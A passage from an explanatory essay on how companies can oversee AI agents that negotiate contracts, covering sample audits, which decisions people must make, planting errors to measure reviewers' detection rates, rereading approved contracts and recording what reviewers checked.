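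To show with 95% confidence that the tool makes serious errors in fewer than 3% of renewals, the company would have to check about 100 renewals and find none. A tool that makes them in 2% of renewals would usually fail that test, so the company would need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

### A small overpayment in 50,000 contracts

Suppose a company's agents sign 50,000 contracts a year worth $10,000 each and overpay by 1% on all of them. The company loses $5 million a year, but only $100 per contract. If a review costs $60 and catches 40% of overpayments, it saves an average of $40, so it isn't worth doing for any single contract. Reviewing all of them would cost $3 million and recover $2 million. Even the 40% detection rate is optimistic, because a price of $10,100 looks much like a price of $10,000.

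Companies give little attention to contracts like these. The consultancy Roland Berger's *Unlocking the hidden value in tail spend* (2026) describes spending on small suppliers as lightly governed and reports that these suppliers often make up 80% to 90% of a company's vendors but only about 20% of its spending.

Here a person should look for the pattern across contracts instead of reviewing them one by one. An analyst could compare 500 of the contracts with quotes from other suppliers. At $200 per contract, the study would cost $100,000, and correcting the agents' target prices could save up to $5 million on next year's contracts.

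Auditors have long worked this way. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, they decide how much total error they can tolerate in an account. They examine every item whose error alone could exceed that amount and sample the rest. In the standard's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of every twentieth item projects $60,000 for the whole account. Similarly, $50,000 of overpayments in a sample of 500 of the 50,000 contracts would project to $5 million across all of them.

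A sample of all contracts can still miss a dangerous minority. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) works through a case in which 1% of items fail 15% of the time, three times the acceptable rate, and the rest fail 2% of the time. An audit of 400 items would have about an 85% chance of passing the whole set. So if 1% of a company's contracts contain exclusivity clauses, the auditor should sample those separately.

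Errors can also spread from one contract to the next, for example when an agent reuses a faulty clause as its template. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a simple model. When the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy in the model is to review nothing if errors don't spread, and about a fifth of actions if they spread at the assumed rate. The exact share depends on that rate, but the model gives a good reason to read some routine contracts even when each review costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent in that contract.

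### Who decides at each stage

Finding errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, have authority it lacks, or have a legal duty to decide. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human involvement that is part of making a decision from involvement that corrects it. The formula applies only to correction. If the directors have to choose how much liability the company will carry, they need to be involved even if they would be bad at spotting errors such as a wrong cross-reference.

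| Decision | Why a person is needed | What the company can delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Missing knowledge | Market research, and questions to managers about what they want |
| Walk-away point | Authority and missing knowledge | Estimates of what the alternatives would cost |
| Unusual clauses | Error detection and missing knowledge | Finding them and explaining what they do |
| Risk allocation | Authority | Applying a limit that people have already set |
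| Concessions outside the mandate | Authority | Preparing the options, and all concessions inside the mandate |
| Signature | Legal duty in some deals, error detection in other high-stakes ones | Signing routine contracts inside the mandate |
| Later amendments | Usually the same reason as for the term they change | Changes that add no significant cost or risk |

**Aims.** People should decide what the company wants before the agent makes an offer, because knowing that the bracket supplier is also an engineering partner is of little use once the agent has threatened it. An AI system can interview the engineers and draft the aims for the head of purchasing to correct.

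**Reservation price.** The price at which a company would walk away depends on what it would do without the deal. An AI system can estimate that another supplier would charge $10.30 for a bracket and need four months to start. Someone responsible for the factory has to decide whether to pay up to $10.60 or risk stopping the production line. Software can then adjust that limit as the price of steel changes.

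**Unusual clauses.** An agent can compare each clause with the company's playbook and mark the ones that differ. A lawyer should then read those clauses together with any others they affect. For example, the liability cap can affect the indemnity. The potential loss from a clause the company has never used is hard to estimate, but even a very small chance of error usually justifies review.

**Risk allocation.** The agent can apply a limit the board has set, such as $1 million of uncovered product liability, if software can check that the contract stays within it. Any other trade-off between price and protection should go to someone with authority to accept a loss of the size at stake.

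A request for a concession outside the mandate must go to someone with the authority to widen the mandate, which a contract reviewer may not have. If managers have approved the same exception ten times, they should change the mandate, because they are probably no longer thinking about each request.

An agent may also be unsure whether a concession inside the mandate is what its principal wants. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold for such cases, assuming the person always answers correctly. The agent should escalate when its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. If asking costs $60 and a mistake costs $5,000, it should ask whenever it is less than 98.8% confident.

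**Signature.** If people have made the earlier decisions well, the person who reads the final contract only has to confirm that it matches what the company decided. Reviewers seem to do this fairly well when they have the contract, a record of the decisions, and a checklist. They are much less likely to notice at this stage that the company should have decided differently. A routine contract within the mandate can go out without a human signature unless the law requires one.

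**Later amendments.** The agent should send each amendment to someone authorized to approve the company's total commitment after the change. Even a short amendment can increase that commitment, as with the extension of the bracket contract from one year to five. The agent can accept a new delivery address by itself, unless the new address changes the freight cost or the tax.

### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

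Airports already test their staff with planted errors. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real baggage and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a detection rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

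A company could do the same with contracts on their way to a reviewer. In the bracket contract, a tester might change Schedule 3 to Schedule 4, shorten the payment term from 60 days to 30, or delete the words that exclude the indemnity from the liability cap. The signing system would have to block the altered version, and the supplier should never receive it.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. Screeners rated 34% of the planted images as unrealistic in some way, for example because the software had put a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A company can avoid unrealistic errors by reusing mistakes it has found in its own contracts.

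A test of reviewers also needs to include omissions and subtle errors, because a test full of obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest.

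Counting only the errors that reviewers catch would reward people who object to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements and counting how often people wrongly change them. It scores reviewers with a standard measure from psychology,

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound items flagged)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose Ana flags 80% of the faulty contracts and 40% of the sound ones, while Ben flags 60% and 5%. Ana scores 1.1 and Ben scores 1.9, so Ben is better at telling them apart.

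Ana may still be the better choice for the $2 million supply agreement. She prevents $40,000 more in expected losses than Ben, which outweighs her extra false alarms unless each one costs more than about $127,000. For routine renewals, where a missed error costs much less, the company would probably prefer Ben.

The number of planted errors also affects the result, because people miss a larger share of the things they're looking for when those things are rare. In an experiment analysed by Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students looked for images of cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. A test with errors in half the contracts would therefore overstate the share of errors reviewers find in ordinary work, where errors are rare.

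But more frequent errors can be useful practice. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, but also raised more false alarms.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. When cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a typical student did, because most of the seven tended to miss the same cell. If a company uses several reviewers for an important contract, a single objection should stop it until someone resolves the point.

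### Rereading approved contracts

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that the tester thought of. To find others, a company can have a second person reread a random sample of approved contracts. Suppose reviewers found and corrected 12 serious errors in 200 contracts, and an auditor rereads 50 of the approved versions and finds three more. At that rate, the reviewers missed about 12 errors in all 200 contracts, so they caught about half. If the auditor also misses half of the errors, the reviewers actually missed about 24 and caught only about a third.

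A purchasing department that audits only the contracts that skipped human review will miss its reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2026 study of software that sorts documents for lawsuits. A sample of only the documents that the software had discarded suggested that the process had found 100% of the relevant ones. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, the figure was 64%. The sample of discards couldn't reveal documents that human reviewers had wrongly marked as irrelevant. The auditor also shouldn't know which contracts a colleague has approved, because this could influence the second reading.

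The PCAOB standard also directs auditors looking for omitted items to start from a source that includes them, because sampling recorded items won't reveal omissions. For a contract, that source is the term sheet or the negotiation log.

The company has to define serious errors before it starts counting them. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Two departments that define errors differently can't compare their detection rates.

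If an AI system checks contracts before people do, the company should plant some errors before the AI check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that companies developing AI measure the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Planting errors only after the AI check would show how well the human reviewers catch errors, but not how many errors get through the whole process.

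### Recording what people checked

A signature doesn't reveal what the signer read. Divergent Options' *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (2026) suggests a short record of which version the reviewer saw, what they checked against which source, what they decided, and who released the document under what authority. For anything nobody checked, the record would state "observed only". An entry for the bracket contract might read:

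> In draft 7, clause 7.2 was compared with the term sheet and contains the 5% cap. Clause 10.1 was compared with clause 9.1, and the indemnity is excluded from the cap. Clause 11.1 was only observed. The head of purchasing, who may approve up to $3 million, released the draft.

If the supplier's insurance later turns out to be inadequate, the company can see from the record that nobody checked clause 11.1. Such a record could also matter in court. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a contractor alleges that the US Army inappropriately used AI to award a contract. An agency facing such a claim would benefit from evidence of what its staff had checked themselves.

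Reviewers can also mark "checked" without checking anything, as Divergent Options acknowledges, so the record should include outcomes that the company can compare with its tests. Lonkar proposes counting how often reviewers correct machine errors, accept them, change correct output unnecessarily, and pass doubtful cases to someone else. A reviewer who reports checking every liability cap but misses most of the planted errors in them may need more time or training.

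*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently. A low score may come from a lack of any of these rather than carelessness.

### Costs and objections

Testing takes time that reviewers could spend on real contracts. If a lawyer at $400 an hour needs half an hour to write, track and remove each planted error, planting 100 a year costs $20,000, plus the reviewers' time. That would be reasonable for a company that signs dozens of $2 million agreements a year, but a company that signs two should probably spend the money on a second lawyer.

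Small tests also give imprecise results. If reviewers catch eight of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, at the 95% confidence level. This hardly affects the decision to review the supply agreement, because review saves more than it costs at any detection rate above 2.5%. But the remaining loss could be anywhere from about $72,000 to $162,000, so a company deciding how much to spend on other protection would want a better estimate.

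Reviewers may resent secret tests, especially if managers use the scores to punish them. They might then flag every unfamiliar clause to protect themselves, which would delay good deals. Telling reviewers in advance that the tests exist, and counting false alarms as well as missed errors, should reduce this problem. Reviewers who know about the tests may also read more carefully as long as the tests continue.

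People can also abuse the formula. A purchasing director whose bonus depends on the agent's savings has an incentive to assume that errors are rare and cheap, since low estimates make review look unnecessary. Someone who doesn't benefit from those savings, such as an internal auditor, should estimate the error rate from the reread contracts and update it whenever the AI model or the type of deal changes.
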